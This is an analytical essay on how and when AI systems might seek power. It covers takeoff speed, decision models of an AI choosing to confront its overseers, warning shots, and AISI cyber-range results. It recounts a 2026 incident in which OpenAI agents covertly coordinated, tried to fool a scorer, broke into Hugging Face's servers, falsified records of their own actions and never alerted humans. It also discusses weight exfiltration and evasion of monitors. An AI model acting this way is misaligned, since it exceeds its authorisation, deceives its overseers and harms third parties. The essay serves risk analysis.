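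Slow growth favours lawful routes to power. In a comment on Carlsmith's framework, Matthew Barnett argues that AI systems would usually do better to gain power lawfully, even if they did not share human values. A system could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services, and spend the proceeds as it likes. If it fought for control of the world instead, it would destroy resources, risk being shut down, and give everyone else, including other AI systems, a reason to fight back.

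Barnett's argument is stronger if growth is slow, because a system that expects to stay competitive for decades, rather than become obsolete in six months, has time to build up a fortune. But a lawful rise can still be harmful. Another commenter imagines AI systems persuading politicians to permit heat pollution from self-replicating factories, which then boils the oceans. Barnett would count that as violent, but he concedes that his argument does not cover a peaceful takeover in which people voluntarily hand over control bit by bit.

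Slow growth also gives companies and governments time to automate things for their own reasons. A drone army takes years to build, but an AI system could seize one that already exists, perhaps within hours. Luuk calls a case like this a "disaster waiting to happen", in which something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists and only a narrow authorisation barrier protects it. Slow growth therefore leaves the quick routes open and may even make them more rewarding, but it also gives people time to protect what they automate.

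### Acting now or waiting

A system that wants power has to decide when to try for it, as well as how. Carlsmith's framework covers part of this decision by comparing the system's favourite takeover plan with its best alternative. The comparison depends on the odds of success, the steps the plan requires, how bad failure would be, how content the system already is, and how much it values the world it would win. In Bostrom's example, an AI takes over the world to make completely sure that it has made one paperclip. Carlsmith points out that this becomes much less appealing if the attempt has even a 1 percent chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed.

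The framework does not deal with timing, but *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) does so with a simple mathematical model. In each period, an AI system earns a reward R, and people shut it down for good with probability p. The system can confront them at a one-off cost C, after which nobody can shut it down. It values a reward one period later at γ times as much, where γ is slightly below 1. Cooperating is then worth R/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and confronting people at once is worth γR/(1 − γ) − C. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperation is worth about 50R and confrontation 99R − C, so the system confronts people unless C is more than about 49 periods' reward.

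In this model, a system never gains by waiting. A takeover always succeeds, and neither what the system loses by attempting one nor the risk of shutdown changes over time, so a system that would gain from confrontation should start immediately and any other system should never start. Choosing when to start becomes a real problem only when conditions change, as they do while AI capabilities are growing.

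Suppose, then, that success is uncertain, that the developer has a 10 percent chance of replacing the system each month, and that replacement and failure both leave the system with nothing. Waiting a month improves the system's prospects only if its chance of success grows by more than a ninth in that time, for example from 18 percent to over 20. If the developer is certain to replace the system next month, the system gains nothing by waiting, even if its best plan has only a 2 percent chance of success. Whether it would try a plan that weak depends on the other considerations in Carlsmith's framework. A system that is fairly content with its work, or that expects some reward for good behaviour, would probably not try it.

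Fast growth makes early attempts to gain power more likely to the extent that developers replace their models sooner and newer models guard against older ones. But a system's odds of success may also improve quickly if people keep giving it more work and access, which would give it a reason to wait. It has even less reason to hurry if it expects its successor to share its goals, because the successor could act later from a stronger position. Whether successive models would have the same unintended goals is unknown, and this may matter more than the exact pace of growth.

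*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents waiting as the smarter strategy, since misaligned systems (those with goals their developers did not intend) could fake good behaviour during training and afterwards to gain power later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a pressure to act sooner. If people can stop a hostile AI only before it becomes superintelligent, they have reason to shut down a suspect system early, and a system that foresees this has reason to move first. This is a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions make the other less safe. Saklakov similarly derives that no stable peace is possible if the AI would lose nothing by confronting people and both sides know it. In practice, people would probably not know which systems were hostile, and a system likely to fail would have something to lose.

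### Warning shots and correction

When a weak system tries to gain power early and people catch it, they get a warning shot. Carlsmith argued in 2021 that such incidents should worry people a great deal, but that it is better for them to happen early, while they are easy to contain and people have time to learn from them. Researchers can also try to provoke such incidents in controlled environments.

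The faster AI capability grows, the less time people have to respond to a warning. Suppose the first clear warning comes from a system one-sixteenth as capable as a dangerous one. Capability must then double four more times to reach the dangerous level, so people have four years to respond if it doubles every year, 16 months if it doubles every four months, and four months if it doubles every month. A company can withdraw a product within days, but finding out why a model misbehaved may take much longer, and new laws often take years.

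Carlsmith thinks it is too optimistic to expect, as some people do, that the warnings from gradual progress will be enough. One reason is that noticing a problem does not solve it. Developers may correct the behaviour they saw without changing the goal behind it. For example, if they penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, they may teach it to lie only when they cannot catch it.

Another reason is that warning shots may become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not the systems become safer. A more capable system can better predict which attempts people would detect, so it makes fewer clumsy ones, and people may conclude that earlier systems caused trouble because they were stupid. Carlsmith adds that the period of clumsy attempts could be very short even if capabilities grow gradually, because a system needs much the same understanding to see that power is useful as it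 does to foresee being caught.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) reports an experiment in which models behaved differently when a prompt contained hints that it was a test. In another experiment, some models did worse on tests when a good result would have made the developers less likely to deploy them. Both findings suggest that good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. But researchers noticed the behaviour, so these models were not yet good at hiding it. *Scheming in the wild* also says that models may become less inclined to scheme as training methods improve.

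Carlsmith's last reason is that some developers may carry on even when everyone knows about the problem. They may think the risk is small, or accept it for profit or an advantage over competitors. He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, top levels of government began paying attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. An AI incident could be much more sudden and easier to trace to a culprit, which might make people act faster.

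He does not think failure is inevitable. In what he calls a corrective feedback loop, people contain an incident and then change the conditions that caused it, by recalling products, passing laws, raising safety standards or making international agreements. A frightening enough incident might lead to worldwide bans that would once have seemed impossible. People have held back from powerful technologies before. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States built less nuclear power than they otherwise would have, perhaps to their detriment, and societies have largely avoided human cloning on ethical grounds.

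Rapid growth can break this loop, because each correction arrives after the systems that prompted it are out of date. But the loop can also fail when growth is slow. If safe systems cost more or work less well than risky ones, careful developers fall behind, as does anyone using safe systems to restrain risky ones. And some misaligned systems may behave well for years because openly trying to take power is not yet worth the risk. They could try once another system's attack, even a failed one, has thrown society into disorder.

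### Would fast growth open the physical routes?

Luuk argues that even a much more capable system could not invent new weapons or manufacturing methods in days, because it would still have to wait for experiments. Physicists, for example, predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. If a system could invent them that quickly, the long build times for physical technology would matter little.

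He illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent searches for useful discoveries. The agent has 100 real hypotheses to consider, and most scenarios add several times as many useless ones. It can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. Its intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. An ordinary agent has β = 0.1 and a superintelligent one has β = 0.9. A test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is.

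If a fraction f of the available hypotheses is productive, the agent picks a productive one with probability β + (1 − β)f. When f is one in twenty, this probability is 14.5 percent for the ordinary agent and 90.5 percent for the superintelligent one, so the superintelligent agent progresses about 6.2 times as fast. When half the hypotheses are productive, it is only about 1.7 times as fast, because a random guess succeeds half the time. As f approaches zero, the ratio rises toward its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

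Luuk ran each scenario 100 times. A digital test took one unit of time and a physical test took 100. These are the average times until the agent had made every gain open to it:

| Scenario | Ordinary | Superintelligent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless hypotheses added | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, many useless hypotheses | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital research | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
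| Digital research with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical research | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical research with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The superintelligent agent in the physical scenario took about eleven times as long as the ordinary agent in the digital one. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time for physical research, compared with 9.4 for digital research. The gap comes mostly from assuming that physical tests take 100 times as long as digital ones, but that assumption is reasonable for many kinds of research.

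Even if Luuk is right that intelligence cannot remove the delay in physical routes, greater intelligence could still bring such a route within reach. Suppose a physical test takes a month. The ordinary agent would then need more than seven years and the superintelligent one just under ten months. Ten months is not fast by Luuk's definition, which is minutes to a couple of weeks. But with capability doubling every four months, the systems around at the end of a ten-month project would be between five and six times as capable as those at the start. Some plans might survive that, while a seven-year project would be hopeless.

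The maximum speed-up of nine also follows directly from an assumption, that β is 0.1 for the ordinary agent. When Luuk compared the superintelligent agent with a weaker agent (β = 0.009), the speed-up was about 55 in both digital and physical research. Nobody knows where human scientists would fall on this scale.

The simulation's most doubtful assumption is that the time per test never changes. A capable system might design better instruments, or experiments that settle several questions at once. Luuk answers that a new method would itself need slow testing, but he concedes that later tests could then become much faster and that the simulation leaves this out. The omission matters because a new instrument needs this testing only once but saves time in every later experiment.

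His agents also run one test at a time. The 902 units amount to about nine physical tests in a row, and several laboratories could probably run some of these at the same time. Luuk replies that running tests in parallel often does not shorten the wait for a decisive result, because one experiment may depend on the outcome of another or take years to finish. He also notes that large programmes of experiments need money and permissions, which people could refuse. Still, the drug-development times he gives may be a poor guide to other projects. Clinical trials take years partly because companies have to protect patients, and a system trying to gain power might skip any test that existed only for safety.

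Some physical routes may need no new discovery, either because the necessary knowledge is already available or because the system can seize existing machines. Luuk agrees that this is possible, so he mainly recommends restricting what AI systems can access and do. In the simulation, approval delays made digital research take nearly five times as long for the superintelligent agent, but only 1.6 times as long for the ordinary agent. The superintelligent agent wasted little time without the delays, so they made up most of its total once added.

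Requiring approvals could lengthen the digital routes that fast growth would otherwise favour. But agents in the simulation cannot bypass approvals, whereas a real system might hack the approval software or deceive the person in charge. Luuk replies that the system would first have to find such a weakness, gain the access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. How hard this would be depends on the particular bank, laboratory or power company, and on whether an approval needs two people and a physical key or just a click.

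## Which routes are open to the systems of 2026?

By the end of 2026, the best AI models could break into a well-secured company network without human help, at least if nobody was defending it at the time. Hacking has the most evidence of any route. Coordination has the second most, largely because of one incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer) attacked another company together. The evidence on most slower routes is thin or comes from older models.

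### Breaking into networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small company with weak security, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

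AISI has since tested stronger models and built harder ranges:

| Range | Results reported | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company) | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | April | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
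| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (well-secured company) | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the newest range, which has much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

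Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models had to do original security research, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The estimate that an AI system needs "weeks or months" to find new flaws in a hard target now looks too long, at least for targets that nobody is monitoring.

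Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't show that the model will always succeed. A model with a 78 percent success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. But an attacker who can pay $168 for another attempt doesn't need every attempt to succeed, unless a failed one alerts the defenders.

Zero Energy ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was looking for intruders and responding to them. AISI had also switched off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity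 Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI considers its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports, partly because larger budgets and better tools could improve them.

AISI also disabled the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks, so its results may overstate what criminals could do with the public versions. This offers less reassurance about power-seeking AI, because developers run their most capable models internally with some safeguards off, as OpenAI was doing in July.

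Progress has also been fast. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises yearly growth from a little under threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

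All these tests measure ability, since AISI told the models to attack. They can't show whether a model would attack a real company without being asked.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did exactly that. Their target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two main accounts of the incident, both from August, are a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

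OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some of them found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service.

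One agent asked for help there on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and got full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this scorer, which OpenAI wasn't using, according to Wijk and colleagues.

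As part of this effort, the agents attacked Hugging Face in search of data that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted private information from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon another was running its own commands on the company's servers. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of linked computers). They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

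Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some unrelated process probably ended their runs. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI took another week to realise that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who had done it, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about other suspicious activity on its systems.

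OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool led staff to another, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked the shared service offline. OpenAI then found that agents had taken control of the service, replaced it, and fixed the flaw they had used. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

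Carlsmith had warned that developers might correct the behaviour they saw without changing its cause. Something like this happened here, as replacing the service did not remove the agents' habit of unauthorised communication. OpenAI had trained the main model while agents were using an earlier message board, and its later review found that the training had reinforced this kind of communication.

### What hundreds of agents could do together

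Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, however long it ran. In less than a week, the agents organized themselves in ways that nobody had designed. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began handing out work to others, which often passed parts of it on. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also invented rules for sharing equipment, such as asking others to hold off or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some started signing their messages cryptographically.

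Some agents were willing to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that were about to run out of budget and persuade them to try risky experiments. If an experiment went wrong, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay, but it agreed after another told it the results would save hundreds.

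But the coordination was often poor. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Another asked everyone to wait, but someone then overwrote its work. Carlsmith thought copies of an AI system might avoid the misunderstandings common in human conspiracies. These agents often misunderstood one another, but they could recover within minutes.

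The agents were much better than people at keeping quiet. If 700 people had plotted a break-in, somebody would probably have told the police or a friend. Many of the agents knew that the attack went beyond their task, and one reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Yet a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. The agents kept quiet without swearing each other to secrecy. Some thought that reporting was not their job, or saw no easy way to do it.

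Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, but a few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it regarded this as manipulating a real person, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident shows how readily copies of one model can cooperate, but it provides little evidence about whether models from rival developers would. Experiments on collusion test that more directly.

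### Were the agents seeking lasting power?

The agents were probably not seeking power. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled around 60 percent as mainly wanting to understand the scorer and roughly 30 percent as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI describes the agents simply as looking for solutions to steal, but on either account they wanted to pass a test.

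The agents' behavior also suggests that they cared little about having power after the test. Some agreed to end their own runs early, whereas instrumental convergence would lead us to expect a system with long-term plans to try to keep running. The main coordinator moved on from Hugging Face when the attack turned up nothing useful for its task. The agents also worked hard to deceive the automated scorer but made very little effort to deceive people.

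Still, they gained internet access, passwords and control of servers that OpenAI never meant them to have, often without a specific use in mind. The same classification found that 66 of the 100 agents had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. This is power-seeking, even if on a small scale and for a short-lived purpose. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reads the incident as a small takeover attempt.

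The agents' gains also outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. The same day, agents reached deep into OpenAI's own cloud systems. The later agents could use what they found without sharing a long-term plan with the earlier ones. A system with no goals beyond its current task could therefore make it easier for a more ambitious successor to gain power.

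The investigation leaves many questions unanswered. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed on the questions with them in advance and could redact their report, though they say the report notes any redaction important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack, and found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

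OpenAI reports that in a test it created afterwards, agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. If this preliminary result holds up, it is good news for customers. But the July agents ran without those protections, and developers will probably keep testing their strongest models that way to find out what they can do.

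Other organisations have had similar trouble. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that during one of the institute's own hacking tests, agents went beyond their task and "took sustained action against real people". AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access, and began monitoring the tests as they ran.

### Seizing computers and spreading to them

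The July incident also shows that current systems can get compute by taking over other people's computers. The agents took over servers at Hugging Face and used another customer's space on a cloud service as a base for the attack, all without paying for it.

Moving onto those computers is harder. When an agent runs commands on a stolen server, the model behind it still runs on the developer's machines. This is why so much of the activity stopped when a large group of runs ended on 12 July. To keep operating after its runs ended, a system would have to copy its weights (the large files of numbers that make up a trained model) to machines with enough specialised chips, start itself there, and avoid being found. Researchers can test these skills one at a time, but a model that passed every test might still fail under real conditions, where it would have to use them all in sequence while people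 tried to stop it.

The incident did bring AI systems somewhat closer to spreading, since the agents found a way onto the internet, took over servers and left tools for later use. Copying a frontier model out of a developer's systems would be a much bigger step, and its difficulty depends mostly on how well the developer guards the weights.

### Hiding from people

The secrecy route is partly open to the systems of 2026. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained false records that agents had made of their own actions. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were all small and obvious trials, though they could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the graders and monitors use a different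 record.

These agents did not try very hard to hide from people. They usually wrote out their plans in readable reasoning, and they generated enough activity to bring down a server. The incident therefore doesn't show how well a current model could deceive investigators if it tried. But there was so much activity that a plan could stay hidden for a while because nobody had read the relevant pages. Reading the transcripts in the time available required AI help that cost roughly $400,000 at OpenAI's prices.

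### Persuasion and money

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems out-argued debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This suggests that current systems could persuade many people to do small things. But keeping someone loyal for months is much harder than getting a donation, especially if the person starts to suspect who is asking and why.

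The recruiters on the agents' message board are weaker evidence. They persuaded other agents to give up their tasks, but most of those agents were copies of the same model and thought their chances were already poor. Human employees would be harder to convince. When the July agents could have emailed a real person, they decided against it.

An AI system might not need much money, because hacking has become so cheap. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts on networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000. The July agents also got accounts and computers without buying anything. A system that could steal what it needed might skip the money route in the early stages.

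A model that can finish a 20-hour hacking task won't necessarily be good at earning money lawfully, which takes different skills. A business has to find and keep customers, deal with banks, and correct its mistakes over months. Fundraising ability would help, but a system would still need somewhere to keep the money and a legal way to spend it.

### Machines and weapons

Cooling Tower is the most direct test of whether AI systems could seize machinery. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of software that runs a plant. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the office computers before reaching the industrial system. By May, it completed the whole attack and reached the simulated plant's controls in 3 of 10 attempts.

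If an AI system of 2026 broke into a real industrial facility, what it could do there would depend on how much of the facility is controlled by software. It might shut down a power station, but it couldn't use the station to build robots. If workers can switch a plant to manual control, the system might not keep control for long.

The evidence on biological weapons is older. A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested whether AI models helped novices with laboratory biology and found no clear effect on its main measure. The trial used models from 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones, and a trial like this can miss a modest benefit. It also measured help to people, whereas an AI system acting for itself would need someone to do the laboratory work, or a laboratory it could run through software.

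### The order in which the routes are opening

The systems of 2026 can already hack, seize ordinary servers, and coordinate with copies of themselves. Agents have done all three to a real company without permission, and models that AISI tested later in the year were considerably better at hacking.

Persuading individuals, hiding from automated checks and taking over machinery that software already controls come next. Current systems can do some of each, but the evidence comes from tests or small trials, and nobody has shown that the results would last against attentive people. Making working copies of themselves on outside computers is probably somewhat further off. Running a profitable business or a loyal human organisation may be further off still, though this part of the order is a guess.

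Building new factories, inventing new weapons and making better chips come last because they take a long time. If a fast takeoff began now, an AI system could use the digital routes but not these.

The order could also change, because defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own networks before an attacker does. OpenAI began doing this after the July incident. Haigh advises organisations to find and fix security flaws within hours rather than days. Few can do that now, but if many learned to, hacking could become harder again while persuasion and automation kept advancing.

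## What decides whether one system leads or many stand level?

A single system is most likely to get far ahead if its developer has a long lead when AI progress speeds up and can keep its advances to itself. Rivals can stay level by copying those advances, stealing them or sabotaging the leader. In 2026, at least two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were close together at the top of public test results.

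Speed matters because a lead in months is worth more when capabilities grow faster. If a developer is L months ahead of its nearest rival and capability doubles every T months, its best system is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the rival's:

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |
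| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

The formula assumes that the rival follows the leader's path L months later. But much progress comes from things both developers can use, such as published research and better chips. If all progress came from such shared sources, every advance would improve both systems by the same factor. A ratio of 1.7 would then stay at 1.7 however fast growth became, and the lead in months would shrink. For example, a three-month lead is three-quarters of a doubling when capability doubles every four months. If capability then began doubling every month, the rival would reach the leader's current level in about three weeks. So faster growth widens the ratio only to the extent that the leader's advances stay private.

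Even an eightfold ratio may fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage, because a model that can do tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as good at winning a conflict. The leader's rivals can also combine against it, and they may own armies and factories that it lacks. But a small ratio might be enough if it takes the leader past some threshold, for example if only its system can find a certain kind of flaw in everyone else's software.

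*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage that AI might give a state. At the lower level, the state could subdue its enemies, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. At the higher level, a "strategic monopoly", it could also remove their ability to retaliate, for example by finding every missile submarine. Only a strategic monopoly looks like a decisive advantage, and nobody knows what ratio of AI capability between a state and its rivals would produce one.

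### Attack times and defence times

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to work out when a lead would let one system eliminate the others, which they call the polarity problem. Their simplest model has two power-seeking AI systems that act independently of people. The first prepares an attack and the second prepares a defence, each as soon as it can. An attack permanently disables a rival if it comes before the rival's defence is finished, and otherwise always fails.

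Suppose one system needs A days to prepare an attack, and a second system, which starts L days later, needs D days to prepare a defence. The first system wins if A is less than L + D. If the attack takes 30 days and the defence takes 10, the first system needs a lead of more than 20 days. If the defence takes longer than the attack, any lead is enough.

The length of the takeoff makes no difference in this model. Both systems take equally long to become able to attack or defend, so the second gets there L days after the first. This is a bit misleading, because faster growth could change the other numbers. A 15-day lead is too short in the example above, but if both systems became able to work twice as fast, the attack would take 15 days and the defence 5, and the leader would win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting AI systems' access to computers and other resources, which would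 have the opposite effect.

They think there is a good case, based mainly on cybersecurity research, for expecting attacks to be quicker than defences. Suppose a program has ten flaws that are equally easy to find, and each side finds one. The defender has only a one in ten chance of having fixed the flaw that the attacker uses. If the defender finds nine, the chance rises to nine in ten. So attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but defenders may have it when both invest a lot.

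This evidence is about breaking into software, which achieves far less than permanently disabling a rival. A system with copies in many places might survive a successful attack, and a real defence would need updating as attacks improved.

A more realistic system would also consider whether an attack is worth the risk. Say that winning is worth 100 to it, living alongside its rival is worth 60, and a failed attack is worth 0. It should attack only if it estimates its chance of success at above 60 percent. If trade with the rival makes peace worth 90, it needs a chance above 90 percent. But if failure would leave it no worse off than peace, even a tiny chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the first system will usually attack unless failure would leave it much worse off, and that the second will almost always defend.

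Allowing either system to attack or defend changes little. The second system could win by attacking only if its lag plus the time it needed to attack was shorter than the time the first needed to defend, and it would risk a strike from the first while it prepared.

Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. A system that might be second has a lower chance of winning and a stronger reason to defend itself. More rivals also make attacks less attractive. An attack with an independent 80 percent chance of succeeding against each of five rivals beats all five only about a third of the time. If the rivals ran similar software, the chances would not be independent, so in the model both the number and the variety of rivals discourage attacks.

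Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar outcome and suggest several ways to make one more likely. Engineers could find and fix flaws before the systems have to defend themselves, and more developers could enter the field, which would probably shorten the front-runner's lead. Developers could also give systems less information about their rivals, raise the penalty for failed attacks, or build systems that gain little from total victory.

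Some of these measures have drawbacks that the model leaves out. With more developers, it is harder to agree not to build dangerous systems and harder to catch any that are built. If the systems are more varied, a safety method that works on one may not work on another.

The paper suggests that it may be easier to change what systems believe and want than to change attack and defence times. That seems optimistic, because a developer that could reliably limit how much its system wanted victory would already have solved much of the problem of power-seeking. According to the paper, the model fits conflicts between AI systems better than conflicts between AI systems and people, which would look more like ordinary wars.

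### Can a slow takeoff still have one winner?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff would probably lead to many systems of comparable power. Companies that developed advanced AI commercially would likely license copies for various uses, and competitors would have time to catch up.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single project could still gain the ability to take over the world. He started from Paul Christiano's prediction that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that during the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of all the others could have conquered them. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the world of 1910. If progress goes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough.

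A project could get such a lead without out-inventing the rest of the world, because it could use everyone's published ideas as well as its own secret ones. Spies and leaks would erode the lead, but Kokotajlo doubted that they would speed up as much as research did. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage in a slow takeoff.

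Christiano replied that a project that kept its technology to itself would fall behind projects that traded, because it would need chips, energy and other companies' inventions. He also thought AI progress depended more on such inputs than on brilliant people having ideas that a company could keep secret. Another objection was that, in an economy growing this fast, a company that sold nothing would soon be poor compared with its rivals. But AI companies now routinely sell the use of a model without revealing how it works, which weakens both objections about trade.

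Kokotajlo later realized that he had made a more serious mistake by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 90 secret ideas and its rival finds 30 new ideas a month, so the project is three months ahead. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times as fast, the same 90 ideas give it a lead of only nine days. It would need 900 secret ideas to stay three months ahead. Leads in time therefore shrink as general progress speeds up, unless the leading project produces much of that progress itself.

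This correction removes the main reason for thinking that an ordinary lead of a year or so would turn into dominance, but it doesn't show that dominance gets harder. Kokotajlo's argument implies that if everything speeds up tenfold, the lead needed for conquest shrinks to a tenth of its length. A project whose own lead shrinks by the same factor is therefore as close to conquest as it was before.

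Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he did not expect this of something as small as a company. Kokotajlo answered that a company could gain control of its government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks instead of fighting it, and that AI systems might already have gained control of the company.

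### When does an economic lead become permanent?

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND economist Sytsma (2026) models a similar contest between two blocs of countries. One has an early lead in AI that can replace human workers, and the model tracks the gaps between the blocs in technology, AI use, and hardware. Left alone, these gaps may close as the follower copies the leader, but they also widen one another. Better AI is useful in more places, wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more chips.

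Suppose the gaps in technology and use would each close at 20 percent a year on their own, but each also adds 10 percent of its own size to the other every year. If the two gaps start out equal, both close at 10 percent a year. If each adds 30 percent instead, both grow at 10 percent a year. In general, the lead grows if the product of the two reinforcing rates is larger than the product of the two closing rates, which can happen without an intelligence explosion.

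A chip shortage slows the leader, because it needs more hardware to use AI more widely. But the shortage can protect the lead if the leader's higher income lets it buy chips faster than the follower can.

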